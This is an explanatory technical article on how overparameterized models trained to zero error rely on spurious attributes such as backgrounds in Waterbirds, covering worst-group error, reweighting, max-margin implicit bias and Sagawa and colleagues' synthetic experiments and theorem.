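# How overparameterization and margin maximization increase reliance on spurious attributes

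## Spurious attributes, worst-group accuracy and zero training error

A spurious attribute is a property that correlates with the label in a classifier's training data but does not determine it. The usual example is from Waterbirds, an image dataset for classifying birds as waterbirds or landbirds. Most waterbirds in it appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land, so a classifier can get most pictures right from the background alone, but it then misclassifies a gull in front of a forest. If the model is also large enough to fit every training example, it can predict from the background and memorize the few birds whose backgrounds do not match, so the problem does not show up in its training error, which is zero.

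In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs in one existing collection and pasting them onto scenes from another. The water backgrounds are oceans or lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo or broadleaf forests. Seabirds and waterfowl are labeled waterbirds, and all other species are labeled landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each class appears on the matching background. In the test set, each class is split evenly between land and water so that there are enough mismatched birds to measure accuracy on them.

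In Waterbirds, the label *y* is waterbird or landbird, and the spurious attribute *a* is a water or land background. The spurious feature is the part of the input that reflects the attribute, here the background pixels. The core feature is the part that is relevant to the label in every setting, here the bird itself. A group is the set of all examples with the same label and attribute value, so Waterbirds has four groups. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists their sizes in the training set: 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. The two groups with matching backgrounds are the majority groups, and the other two are the minority groups. A rule that used only the background would classify 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%) correctly but would get every minority image wrong.

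Average accuracy hides this kind of failure. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, therefore evaluate a model by its worst-group error:

$$\mathrm{Err}_{\mathrm{wg}}(w) = \max_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y \mid g}\big[\ell_{0\text{-}1}(w;(x,y))\big]$$

*w* is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and the loss inside the brackets is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Worst-group error is the highest error rate in any single group, and worst-group accuracy is one minus this number. The background rule has an average error of 5% on the training mixture and a worst-group error of 100%.

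### The other two standard datasets

CelebA is a collection of celebrity faces. The task is to tell blond hair from other hair, with gender as the spurious attribute, and 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) reports that 24.2% of the women and 2.0% of the men are blond. The correlation differs from the one in Waterbirds because nearly all blond people in the data are women, but most women are not blond, and non-blond women are the largest group. In practice, the "minority" in CelebA experiments is blond men.

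MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs, and the classifier has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Because of the way crowd workers wrote the sentences, the words "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" appear mostly in contradictions. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) reports that 14,671 training pairs have one of these words in the second sentence, and 11,158 of those pairs are contradictions. Dividing the pairs by label and by whether the second sentence has a negation word gives six groups. The smallest contains 1,521 entailments with a negation word, out of 206,175 training pairs.

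All three datasets remain in use, though Waterbirds has the obvious weakness that its pictures are collages. *SpurLens* (2025) tested multimodal language models, which take images as well as text, on Waterbirds without training them on it. Every model showed a significant gap of the kind a spurious correlation would produce, but the artificial look of the pictures may account for some of the errors.

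### Four training objectives

Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that grows as the prediction for an example gets worse. Empirical risk minimization (ERM), the default, minimizes the average loss over all training examples. Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by a weight first, usually one over the share of its group in the training data:

$$\hat{\mathcal{R}}_{\mathrm{reweight}}(w) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_{(x,y,g)}\left[\frac{1}{\hat{p}_g}\,\ell(w;(x,y))\right]$$

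where $\hat{p}_g$ is the fraction of training examples in group *g*. In Waterbirds each waterbird on land then counts about 62 times as much as a landbird on land, and the four groups contribute equally to the total. Subsampling reaches the same balance by throwing data away: it keeps 56 random images from every group and trains with ERM on the remaining 224. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimizes the average loss of whichever group has the highest:

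$$\min_w \; \max_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \hat{\mathbb{E}}_{(x,y) \mid g}\big[\ell(w;(x,y))\big]$$

All of these objectives except ERM require a group label for every training example, though not for the examples the model is later used on. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that simply balancing the data by subsampling or reweighting did as well as the more elaborate methods of the time. In their experiments, group labels mattered more for choosing between trained models than for training them.

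Comparing ERM with reweighting is also a way to check the datasets. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) trained the same network both ways and measured how much more likely the correct labels in the worst test group were under the reweighted version, as a log-likelihood ratio. The ratio was 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds and -0.15 for MultiNLI, and using group DRO instead of reweighting gave almost identical values. They also expected the same methods to work best on datasets with similar values. This held better for Waterbirds and CelebA than for most datasets, and it failed for MultiNLI. It seems reasonable to give MultiNLI results less weight as evidence about spurious attributes, since much of that task's difficulty evidently has other causes.

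### Fitting every example

A model is overparameterized when it has enough capacity to fit every training example. It interpolates when it does fit them all, reaching zero training error. In the 2019 paper, Sagawa and colleagues used ERM to train standard networks for images (ResNet-50) and text (BERT) to nearly zero training error. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Dataset | Worst group, training | Average, test | Worst group, test |
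|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 100.0 | 97.3 | 60.0 |
| CelebA | 99.9 | 94.8 | 41.1 |
| MultiNLI | 99.9 | 82.5 | 65.7 |

The Waterbirds average weights each group by its share of the training data because the test set has a different mix of groups. The networks classified essentially every minority example correctly during training, then misclassified a third or more of the new examples from the worst group. Researchers call this memorization, meaning that the model fits a training example through details peculiar to it, and the fit does not carry over to new examples.

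For average accuracy, the old textbook advice to avoid interpolation (fitting the training data exactly) by using a smaller model turned out to be wrong. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) plots test error against the number of parameters. The error first falls, then climbs to a peak around the size at which the model can only just fit the training data, then falls again, typically to below its earlier low. This pattern is called double descent. In one experiment, on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, a model with 10,000 random features fitted the data exactly but was useless as a classifier. Adding more features steadily improved it until it beat every model too small to interpolate.

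Their explanation is based on the norm of the weights, the square root of the sum of their squares. At the peak, the model can barely fit the data, and doing so requires large, finely balanced weights. A bigger model can fit the data exactly in many ways, some with much smaller weights, and Belkin and colleagues chose the fit with the smallest norm. In a toy problem with ten data points, the (scaled) norm dropped from about 695 with 40 features to about 159 with 4,000, and the curve through the points became visibly smoother. The peak also occurs at a smaller model size when the dataset is small. With two classes, a network needs roughly as many parameters as there are examples, so a few thousand would be enough for Waterbirds, whereas ImageNet, with about a million images and a thousand classes, might need a billion.

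The second descent also appears on the spurious-correlation datasets. Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained models of increasing size with ERM, and average test error kept falling beyond the size at which training error reached zero, to 4.2% on Waterbirds and 4.6% on CelebA. However, larger models can do worse on the minority even as their average error falls.

### Margins and the smallest weights

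When many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, a model's accuracy on new data depends on which set training finds. For linear classifiers, this set can be determined exactly.

A linear classifier multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds up the results and predicts +1 or -1 according to the sign of the sum, $w \cdot x$. The margin of an example is its label times that sum, $y\,(w \cdot x)$, which is positive when the prediction is correct. Data are linearly separable if some choice of weights gives every example a positive margin. With far more features than examples this is almost guaranteed. As *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) notes, one can then solve $w \cdot x_i = y_i$ for all examples at once, which makes every margin exactly 1. Many other weights would separate the data as well. The max-margin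 classifier is the one with the smallest norm among those that give every example a margin of at least 1:

$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_{w} \|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\,(w \cdot x_i) \ge 1 \;\text{ for all } i$$

The name is a little puzzling, because the formula minimizes the norm of the weights and only requires the margins to reach 1. An example with two points shows why this produces the widest margin. Suppose a positive example is at (2, 1) and a negative one is at (-2, 1). The weights (1, 1) separate them, with margins of 3 and 1. Their norm is √2, about 1.41, and their boundary is a diagonal line about 0.71 from the negative point. The weights (0.5, 0) also separate the points, with a margin of 1 for each. Their norm is 0.5, their boundary is the vertical axis, and both points are 2 away from it.

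In each case the distance from the boundary to the nearest point is one divided by the norm of the weights, because any point's distance from the boundary is its margin divided by that norm. Doubling all the weights doubles every margin and leaves the boundary where it was, so one can always rescale a separating classifier until its smallest margin is exactly 1. Among classifiers rescaled this way, the one with the smallest norm has the greatest distance from its boundary to the nearest point.

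Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that ordinary training leads to this same classifier, although neither the norm nor the margin constraint appears in the objective. They considered gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, on the logistic loss $\log(1 + e^{-m})$ of an example with margin *m*. This loss gets ever closer to zero as the margin grows but never reaches it. On separable data the weights therefore grow without limit, and only their direction can settle. For any starting point and a small enough step size, the weights after *t* steps are

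$$w(t) = \hat{w}\,\log t + \rho(t)$$

where the remainder $\rho(t)$ grows far more slowly than $\log t$. Dividing by the norm leaves the direction of the max-margin classifier.

Once the margins are large, an example with margin $m$ influences the weight updates in proportion to roughly $e^{-m}$. Suppose two examples have margins of 1 and 2. When the weights have grown tenfold, the margins are 10 and 20, and the closer example has about 22,000 times as much influence. Late in training, only the examples nearest the boundary matter, and the weights line up with a combination of them, which is also the condition that characterizes the max-margin solution. Reweighting the examples does not change this limit, which is why reweighting has trouble in models that fit every training example.

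The theorem is a limited guide to how trained networks behave. Convergence is very slow. After *t* steps of training, the loss shrinks like 1/*t*, but for almost all datasets the distance to the max-margin direction shrinks only like 1/log *t*, so halving that distance requires squaring the number of steps. A network that stops training after a fixed number of passes may be well short of the limit. Soudry and colleagues also note that other optimizers, such as the widely used Adam, lead to different solutions. The main result concerns linear models, so it applies most directly to a linear classifier on top of a network's fixed features, which is the case Holstege and colleagues used it to analyze in 2026.

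The review *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) uses the max-margin result to explain why models that fit their training data perfectly still do well on new data, since standard bounds imply that classifiers with large margins generalize. But those bounds concern average error on new examples drawn from the same mixture as the training set. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that mixture, so errors on them have little effect on the average.

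## Experiments in which larger models did worse on the minority

Because the minority has little effect on average accuracy, a change that improves the average can hurt the worst group without anyone noticing. In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues found that increasing a model's size can do this. They trained models of many sizes on the same data, from too small to fit it to far larger than necessary, and measured each group's test error separately.

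All of the main experiments used the reweighted objective, and the result depends on this. The rule that labels every Waterbirds image by its background has a training error of only 5% under ERM but 50% under reweighting, because it fails on two of the four groups. A model too small to memorize the mismatched birds therefore has to use the bird itself to lower the reweighted loss, while a model large enough to memorize them can do so and use the background for the other images.

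### CelebA and Waterbirds

The CelebA experiment used a ResNet10, a small image network with ten layers, and increased its width from 1 to 96 by adding filters (pattern detectors) to each layer. The narrowest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%, while networks that reached zero training error had worst-group errors of over 60%, worse than random guessing. A model that does this badly on a two-way choice must be relying on something that points to the wrong answer. For blond men that is presumably their gender, although the general rarity of blond hair in the data would push in the same direction.

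Meanwhile, the average test error fell as the network grew. This is possible because blond men make up only 0.85% of the training images. In a test set with the same mix, raising their error from 25.6% to 60% adds about 0.3 percentage points to the average, which a small improvement on everyone else can outweigh.

The Waterbirds experiment varied the number of inputs to a logistic regression (a linear classifier that uses the logistic loss) rather than the size of a network. The inputs were random features, which are fixed functions of the image with randomly drawn weights. More features make a larger model, and their number ranged from 1 to 10,000. With 90 features, the worst-group error was 26.6%. Among the models that reached zero training error, the best had a worst-group error of 42.4%. The average error again fell with size. Up to a point, more features help every group, because a single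 random feature carries very little information about a bird.

In the slides for their conference talk, Sagawa and colleagues interpret the results to mean that the small models learn the core feature, while the overparameterized ones learn the spurious feature and memorize the minority. The error rates fit this account, but a large model might also do badly on new images of waterbirds on land merely because the 56 such images in the Waterbirds training set are too few to learn from. In that case, its use of the background would not be the main problem. Separating the two explanations requires data in which the core feature is certain to look the same in every group and the experimenter can turn off the spurious feature, and photographs meet neither condition.

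### A synthetic dataset with adjustable noise

Sagawa and colleagues therefore generated a dataset of 3,000 training points from random numbers. Each point has a label *y* and a spurious attribute *a*, both either +1 or -1, and the two agree for 90% of the points. Those points are the majority. The input consists of a core feature, which depends only on the label, and a spurious feature, which depends only on the attribute:

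$$x_{\text{core}} \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mathbf{1},\, \sigma^2_{\text{core}} I_d), \qquad x_{\text{spu}} \mid a \sim \mathcal{N}(a\mathbf{1},\, \sigma^2_{\text{spu}} I_d)$$

Each feature is a list of *d* = 100 numbers. Every number in the core feature is the label plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2_{\text{core}}$, and every number in the spurious feature is the attribute plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2_{\text{spu}}$. In the main experiment, $\sigma^2_{\text{core}}$ was 100 and $\sigma^2_{\text{spu}}$ was 1.

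A single core number is almost useless for predicting the label, because its signal is 1 and its noise has a standard deviation of 10. Averaging all 100 core numbers reduces that standard deviation to 1, and the sign of the average then gives the wrong label about 16% of the time in every group. The average of the spurious numbers has noise with a standard deviation of only 0.1, so it identifies the attribute with nearly no error. A rule that uses only the spurious feature is therefore wrong only on the 10% of points where attribute and label disagree.

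The spurious rule misclassifies 10% of the points and the core rule 16%, so the spurious rule is better under ERM. Under reweighting, the core rule is better because its weighted error is still only 16%, while the points the spurious rule gets wrong carry half of the total weight. A small model trained with reweighting should therefore rely on the core feature, even though it is noisy.

The results resembled those on the photographs. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while large models had about 55%, slightly worse than chance. The small model's error was well above the 16% achievable with the core feature, but it was evidently using that feature. A shortage of minority examples cannot fully explain the large models' errors, because the core feature has the same distribution in all four groups, so anything a model learns about it from the 2,700 majority points applies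 equally to the 300 minority points.

Sagawa and colleagues summarize the noise levels in one number, the spurious-core information ratio:

$$r_{\text{s:c}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{core}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{spu}}}$$

The ratio is 100 in the main experiment. A high value means that the spurious feature indicates the attribute much more reliably than the core feature indicates the label.

### Turning off the spurious feature and balancing the groups

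One control experiment removed the signal from the spurious feature, leaving only noise. The attribute still agreed with the label for 90% of the points, but the model had no information about the attribute. Larger models then no longer did worse than smaller ones on the worst group. Size alone therefore does not cause the problem, even when the core feature is this noisy and the model fits every noisy point exactly.

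Another control kept the spurious signal and made the groups equally large. The attribute was as easy to read as before, but it no longer helped to predict the label. In this setting, larger models had lower worst-group error than small ones, as one would expect from double descent.

The harm thus requires both an unequal split and an informative spurious feature. Sagawa and colleagues varied the two together and found that larger models did increasingly badly on the worst group as the majority fraction and the information ratio rose. When either was low enough, larger models did better. The arithmetic above helps explain why. If the core noise had a variance of 1 instead of 100, the sign of the core average would almost never be wrong, and a model that used it would have no exceptions to memorize, whereas it has many at an information ratio of 100. Sagawa and colleagues also proved, for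 a simplified linear model, that when the ratio is high, memorizing the minority can take smaller weights than using the core feature.

This is harder to apply to real datasets. The majority fraction is easy to count, and easy to change by discarding majority examples. When Sagawa and colleagues did that, large models had low error on the minority too. But nobody knows the variance of the noise in a photograph, so the information ratio for Waterbirds or CelebA can't be computed directly. An ocean or forest background is probably easier to recognize than the difference between a seabird and a songbird, which would put Waterbirds in the range where larger models do worse on the minority.

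### Small models also did badly under ERM

The finding does not carry over to ERM. When Sagawa and colleagues trained the same kinds of models with ERM, the worst-group error was high at every size: above 50% on CelebA, at least 44% on Waterbirds, and above 48% on the synthetic data. Small size alone was not enough to make a model ignore the spurious feature.

Reweighting helped small models a great deal but large ones hardly at all. On Waterbirds, the 90-feature model had a worst-group error of 26.6% with reweighting, compared with 44% for ERM. The best reweighted interpolating model only reduced the error to 42.4%. On CelebA, reweighted interpolating models did no better than those trained with ERM. For someone who has no group labels and so cannot reweight, these experiments give no reason to choose a smaller model.

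Later work supports this reading. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) repeated the 2020 experiments with ERM and again found worst-group errors near 50% on both datasets for the larger models. These errors did not increase with model size. Error under ERM can also differ a lot between the two minority groups. For an ERM-trained network on Waterbirds, the conference slides report errors of 0.4% for landbirds on land, 5% for waterbirds on water, 21% for landbirds on water and 40% for waterbirds on land, which is also the smallest group.

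The evidence on real images is also limited. Only the CelebA experiment varied the size of a trained network, and it used a single architecture. The Waterbirds experiment used fixed random features, so a larger model had more features but did not learn better ones. A trained network changes its features as it learns, and one pretrained on a large collection of other images may start with features that already distinguish birds well. These differences could matter quite a lot, because *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) reports that larger models generally do better on the worst group when they have suitable pretraining and the classes are balanced.

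### Standard training on nine small datasets

More recent work supports the other half of the interpretation, that networks predict from the spurious attribute and memorize the exceptions. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) mainly compared methods for correcting biased classifiers, which it first produced with ordinary ERM. Every classifier was a ResNet-18 trained from random weights, so the results show how a network does on a minority after standard training, but not whether a smaller network would do better.

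The experiments used two versions of each of four datasets. In one version, the spurious attribute agrees with the label for 98% of the images in both classes, leaving two minority groups. In the other, the attribute splits one class evenly and the other 98 to 2, leaving one minority group. Each version has 800 training images, with 8 in each minority group. The ninth dataset, of ovarian follicles under a microscope, has a natural correlation and larger minority groups, the smallest with 93 training images. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

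| Task | Spurious attribute | Minority groups | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright or dark square | Background brightness | 2 | 100.0 | 1.8 |
| Bright or dark square | Background brightness | 1 | 100.0 | 12.0 |
| Smiling or not | Opacity of a watermark | 2 | 12.5 | 7.3 |
| Smiling or not | Opacity of a watermark | 1 | 100.0 | 1.0 |
| Blond or not | Gender | 2 | 100.0 | 38.2 |
| Blond or not | Gender | 1 | 100.0 | 40.6 |
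| Cancer in tissue or not | Hospital | 2 | 100.0 | 9.2 |
| Cancer in tissue or not | Hospital | 1 | 100.0 | 42.1 |
| Stage of a follicle | Size of the follicle | 2 | 49.4 | 48.1 |

In seven of the nine cases, the network classified every training image correctly, including the minority, but got most new images from the worst group wrong. In the other two, it did badly on the worst group even in training. On the follicles, it did about equally badly on that group in training and in testing, so it had not memorized the group. On one of the smiling datasets, it got only one of the worst group's eight training images right. A network can evidently rely on a spurious attribute without memorizing the exceptions, and in that case the problem is visible in the training accuracy of each group.

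The way Delzer and Bender chose which network to keep may have further lowered accuracy on the minority groups. They trained for up to 300 passes over the data and kept the version with the highest average accuracy on a validation set. Except for the follicles, the validation set had the same artificial correlation as the training data and only two images from each minority group. In the versions with two minority groups, a network that ignored the core feature could therefore score 98% on it.

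The experiment with squares shows most directly what the networks learned. The label is the brightness of a small red square and the spurious attribute is the brightness of the background, so Delzer and Bender could generate images with every combination of the two and plot the predictions. With two minority groups, the network's prediction depended almost entirely on the background, even though the network had classified all 16 minority training images correctly. This is stronger evidence of memorization than low test accuracy, because it rules out the possibility that the network had learned the core feature but applied it poorly.

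Worst-group accuracy also varied with the kind of spurious attribute. It was 12% or lower when the attribute was background brightness or watermark opacity, but around 40% when it was gender. Delzer and Bender attribute this to simplicity, since a network can read brightness directly from the image but has to combine many cues, such as beards, makeup and chin shape, to recognize gender. This explanation is consistent with the information ratio, but the ratio measures how noisy a feature is, and gender may be clear from a face yet complicated for a network to extract. The tasks also differ in how hard the core feature is to learn, so we cannot tell from this comparison which of these properties matters most.

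## Why memorizing the minority can cost less than using the core feature

In the synthetic experiment, large models used the spurious feature and memorized the minority points. They could have fitted the data just as well by using the core feature and memorizing the points it misclassified. To explain why the models did not do this, Sagawa and colleagues analyzed a simpler, linear model in which memorizing a point adds a definite amount to the norm of the weights. The max-margin classifier is the fit with the smallest norm, so these amounts determine which of the two solutions it uses.

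### A linear model with noise features

Each input consists of one core number, one spurious number and a list of *N* noise numbers:

$$x_{\text{core}} \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y,\, \sigma^2_{\text{core}}), \qquad x_{\text{spu}} \mid a \sim \mathcal{N}(a,\, \sigma^2_{\text{spu}}), \qquad x_{\text{noise}} \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0,\, \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{N} I_N\right)$$

The label *y* and the attribute *a* are +1 or -1 as before, and there are $n_{\text{maj}}$ majority points and $n_{\text{min}}$ minority points. A core variance of 1 matches the earlier synthetic dataset, where the average of the 100 core numbers had a variance of 1. The noise numbers carry no information about *y* or *a*. Their variance shrinks as *N* grows, so the squared length of the noise vector stays close to $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$. Increasing *N* therefore makes the model larger without making the noise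 stronger.

The classifier has a weight for each number, $w = [w_{\text{core}}, w_{\text{spu}}, w_{\text{noise}}]$. It can memorize only through $w_{\text{noise}}$, whereas the random-feature models in the earlier experiments could use any accidental detail of the input. Sagawa and colleagues compared both kinds of model at matching noise levels and found similar worst-group errors once the models were overparameterized.

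Memorization works in this model because random vectors in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal. The dot product of two different points' noise vectors is a sum of *N* small products that are equally likely to be positive or negative, so they mostly cancel. The sum's typical size is $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}/\sqrt{N}$, while the dot product of a noise vector with itself, which is its squared length, is about $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$. With a squared length of 10 and a million noise features, these values are about 0.01 and 10.

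Suppose $w_{\text{noise}}$ includes 0.2 times the noise vector of one training point. This shifts the model's output on that point by 0.2 × 10 = 2, enough to turn a margin of -1 into a margin of 1. On any other point, the shift is around 0.002, so the correction barely affects new examples from the same group.

These small shifts can add up when a model memorizes many points, so *N* has to be large relative to the size of the dataset. A much smaller *N* is enough to make any two noise vectors nearly orthogonal. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) adapts the model and, for near-orthogonality, assumes only that the number of noise features is much larger than the logarithm of the number of examples.

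The noise weights of the smallest-norm classifier are always a combination of the training points' noise vectors:

$$w_{\text{noise}} = \sum_i \alpha^{(i)} x^{(i)}_{\text{noise}}$$

Any component orthogonal to all of these vectors would increase the norm without changing a single training margin. The coefficient $\alpha^{(i)}$ thus measures how heavily the model relies on the noise of point *i*. By the formal definition, a model γ-memorizes the point if

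$$|\alpha^{(i)}| \ge \frac{\gamma^2}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

for some constant γ. Multiplying both sides by $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ gives a more intuitive version, which is that the point's own noise moves the model's output on it by at least $\gamma^2$. The main proof sets $\gamma^2$ to 0.9. A point then counts as memorized if its noise supplies at least 0.9 of margin, when the whole requirement is 1.

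### What it costs to fit a point with noise

Call a classifier a separator if it gives every training point a margin of at least 1. For any choice of $w_{\text{core}}$ and $w_{\text{spu}}$, some points will reach this margin from the two features alone and others will fall short. Let $s_i$ be the shortfall of point *i*, or zero if there is none. The noise has to make up the shortfall, which takes a coefficient of size $s_i/\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ and adds $s_i^2/\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ to the squared norm. If the noise vectors are exactly orthogonal and equally long, the smallest separator with these two feature weights has the squared norm

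$$\|w\|^2 = w_{\text{core}}^2 + w_{\text{spu}}^2 + \frac{1}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}} \sum_{i} s_i^2$$

With enough noise features, every choice of feature weights can therefore fit the training data, but some choices have a larger norm. The sum gives all points equal weight and doesn't include the group weights of the reweighted objective. Minimizing it is much like ERM on the two features, with the squared shortfall as the loss, so a large majority dominates the result.

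A separator that uses only the spurious feature can fit the entire majority with a weight of about 1, provided the spurious feature has little noise. It then needs to memorize only the minority, where the spurious feature points the wrong way. Sagawa and colleagues' first proposition states that, for large *N* and with high probability, some separator of this kind satisfies

$$\|w^{\text{use-spu}}\|^2 \le \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\text{min}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

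for constants $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$. To prove it, they construct such a separator, with a spurious weight of 1.3125 and enough noise to move the output on each minority point by 2.61. The values exceed 1 and 2 because the proof lets the spurious number deviate from the attribute by up to 0.2. The squared norm of this separator is about $1.7 + 6.8\, n_{\text{min}}/\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$.

A separator that uses only the core feature treats both groups alike, but the core feature is noisy. With a variance of 1, about 16% of the points in every group have a core number with the wrong sign. No positive core weight can help them, and a larger one makes their shortfalls worse. At least this fraction of all *n* training points has to be memorized whatever the core weight, and the second proposition follows:

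$$\|w^{\text{use-core}}\|^2 \ge \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

With $\gamma^2 = 0.9$, the constant $\gamma_3$ is about 0.13. The norm of the spurious solution thus grows with the number of minority points, while the norm of the core solution grows with the total number of points. If the minority is a small enough fraction of the data, the spurious solution has the smaller norm.

### An example with 1,000 points

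Suppose there are 950 majority points and 50 minority points. The core number has a variance of 1, the spurious number equals the attribute exactly, and the noise vectors are orthogonal with a squared length of 10.

With a spurious weight of 1 and no core weight, every majority point has a margin of exactly 1 and needs no noise. Every minority point has a margin of -1, so its shortfall is 2:

$$\|w\|^2 = 1^2 + 50 \times \frac{2^2}{10} = 1 + 20 = 21$$

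Lowering the weight from 1 to 0.89 reduces the total slightly, to 19.8. This leaves small shortfalls in the majority but reduces the larger ones in the minority.

With a core weight of *c* and no spurious weight, a point's margin is $c(1+z)$, where *z* is a standard normal random number. The expected squared norm is

$$\|w\|^2 = c^2 + \frac{1000}{10}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, 1 - c(1+z))^2\big]$$

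For *c* = 1, the shortfall is $-z$ for the half of the points where *z* is negative. The average squared shortfall over all points is then 0.5, and the total is 1 + 100 × 0.5 = 51. A larger weight lifts more points over the margin but pushes those with the wrong sign further below it, and at *c* = 2 the total is about 88. The best value is *c* = 0.66, where the average squared shortfall is 0.462:

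$$\|w\|^2 \approx 0.66^2 + 100 \times 0.462 \approx 0.4 + 46.2 \approx 47$$

The core solution therefore has more than twice the squared norm of the spurious one. At this weight, about 70% of the points need some contribution from noise.

The max-margin classifier uses both features in this example. Minimizing the norm over both weights gives a spurious weight of about 0.80, a core weight of about 0.42 and a squared norm of 14.6. The table compares the solutions. A point counts as memorized if its noise adds at least 0.9 to its margin.

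| Solution | Core weight | Spurious weight | Points memorized | Squared norm | Error on new minority points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 50% |
| Core feature only | 0.66 | 0 | about 200 | 47 | 16% |
| Spurious feature only | 0 | 1 | 50 | 21 | 100% |
| Smallest norm overall | 0.42 | 0.80 | about 47 | 14.6 | over 80% |

The smallest-norm classifier uses the core feature, but its weight on the spurious feature is almost twice as large, and the spurious feature outweighs the core feature on most minority points. Its error on new majority points, where the two features reinforce each other, is about 0.2%.

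Sagawa and colleagues describe the result as a preference for memorizing as few points as possible. This is a good summary here, but the norm also depends on how far each point falls short of the margin. Each minority point in the spurious solution adds 0.4 to the squared norm, four times as much as a point in the noise-only solution, because the noise has to cancel the wrong prediction before it can supply the margin. The spurious solution still has a small norm because there are only 50 minority points.

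If the minority were large enough, the core solution would have the smaller norm. With a spurious weight of 1, the spurious solution's squared norm is 1 plus 0.4 for each minority point, while the core solution's stays at 47 however the 1,000 points divide into groups. The two norms are equal at about 114 minority points. Because the smallest-norm classifier can mix the two solutions, it would shift gradually toward the core feature as the minority grew.

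### The theorem

The propositions compare two extreme kinds of separator. Theorem 1 of the same paper covers the max-margin classifier itself. Suppose the data satisfy all of these conditions:

- The majority fraction is at least $1 - \frac{1}{2001}$, and there are at least 100 minority points.
- The core variance $\sigma^2_{\text{core}}$ is at least 1.
- The spurious variance $\sigma^2_{\text{spu}}$ is at most $\frac{1}{16 \log (100\, n_{\text{maj}})}$.
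- The squared noise length $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ is at most $\frac{n_{\text{maj}}}{600^2}$.

Then there is a number $N_0$ such that, for every $N > N_0$ and with high probability over the training data,

$$\mathrm{Err}_{\mathrm{wg}}(\hat{w}) \ge \frac{2}{3}$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the max-margin classifier. For *N* = 0, a majority fraction of exactly $1 - \frac{1}{2001}$, a core variance of 1 and a spurious variance of 0, the classifier trained with reweighting has a worst-group error below 1/4 as the groups become infinitely large.

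The proof for large *N* begins with the spurious separator from the first proposition. The max-margin classifier's norm cannot exceed this separator's, which limits how many points it can memorize. Each memorized point adds at least about $0.81/\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ to the squared norm, and the spurious separator's squared norm is about $1.7 + 6.8\, n_{\text{min}}/\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$. With 2,000 majority points for every minority point, the max-margin classifier can memorize at most 0.5% of the majority. The 1.7 barely affects this limit because the noise length is capped.

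The core and spurious features together must therefore give nearly all majority points a positive margin. If the core variance is 1 and we ignore the small noise in the spurious feature, this margin is $w_{\text{core}}(1+z) + w_{\text{spu}}$. After allowing for sampling error, it must be positive for about 99.4% of the points, so its mean must be at least 2.51 standard deviations above zero. The mean is $w_{\text{core}} + w_{\text{spu}}$ and the standard deviation is $w_{\text{core}}$, so the spurious weight must be at least 1.51 times the core weight.

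On a new minority point, the spurious feature points to the wrong label, so the margin is $w_{\text{core}}(1+z) - w_{\text{spu}}$. This is negative whenever *z* is below 0.51, which happens about 69% of the time. The bound of 2/3 is slightly lower to allow for the approximations. If the classifier could memorize up to 2.3% of majority points instead of about 0.6%, the same argument would guarantee an error of only 50%.

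With no noise features, the model cannot memorize, and the data are not separable. Reweighting gives each label the same total weight on either attribute, so the attribute is uninformative about the label. As the dataset grows, the weights approach $2/\sigma^2_{\text{core}}$ for the core feature and 0 for the spurious one, and the error in every group approaches 16%. The theorem's upper bound on this error is 25%. Under ERM, the spurious weight would approach log 2000, about 7.6, compared with 2 for the core feature, and the model would misclassify more than 99% of new minority points. As in the experiments, the small model's advantage depends on reweighting, while the result for large *N* applies to both objectives.

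### How extreme the conditions are

The theorem requires at least 100 minority points, making up at most 1 in 2,001 examples, so the dataset must have more than 200,000 examples. In Waterbirds, the minority groups make up 5% of fewer than 5,000 images. At the smallest size the theorem allows, the spurious variance can be at most about 0.004, which makes the spurious-core information ratio at least about 270. The squared noise length can be at most 0.56. The example with 1,000 points has too large a minority fraction and too few minority points. Its squared noise length is also too large, at 10, while the theorem would allow only 0.0026 for a majority of 950.

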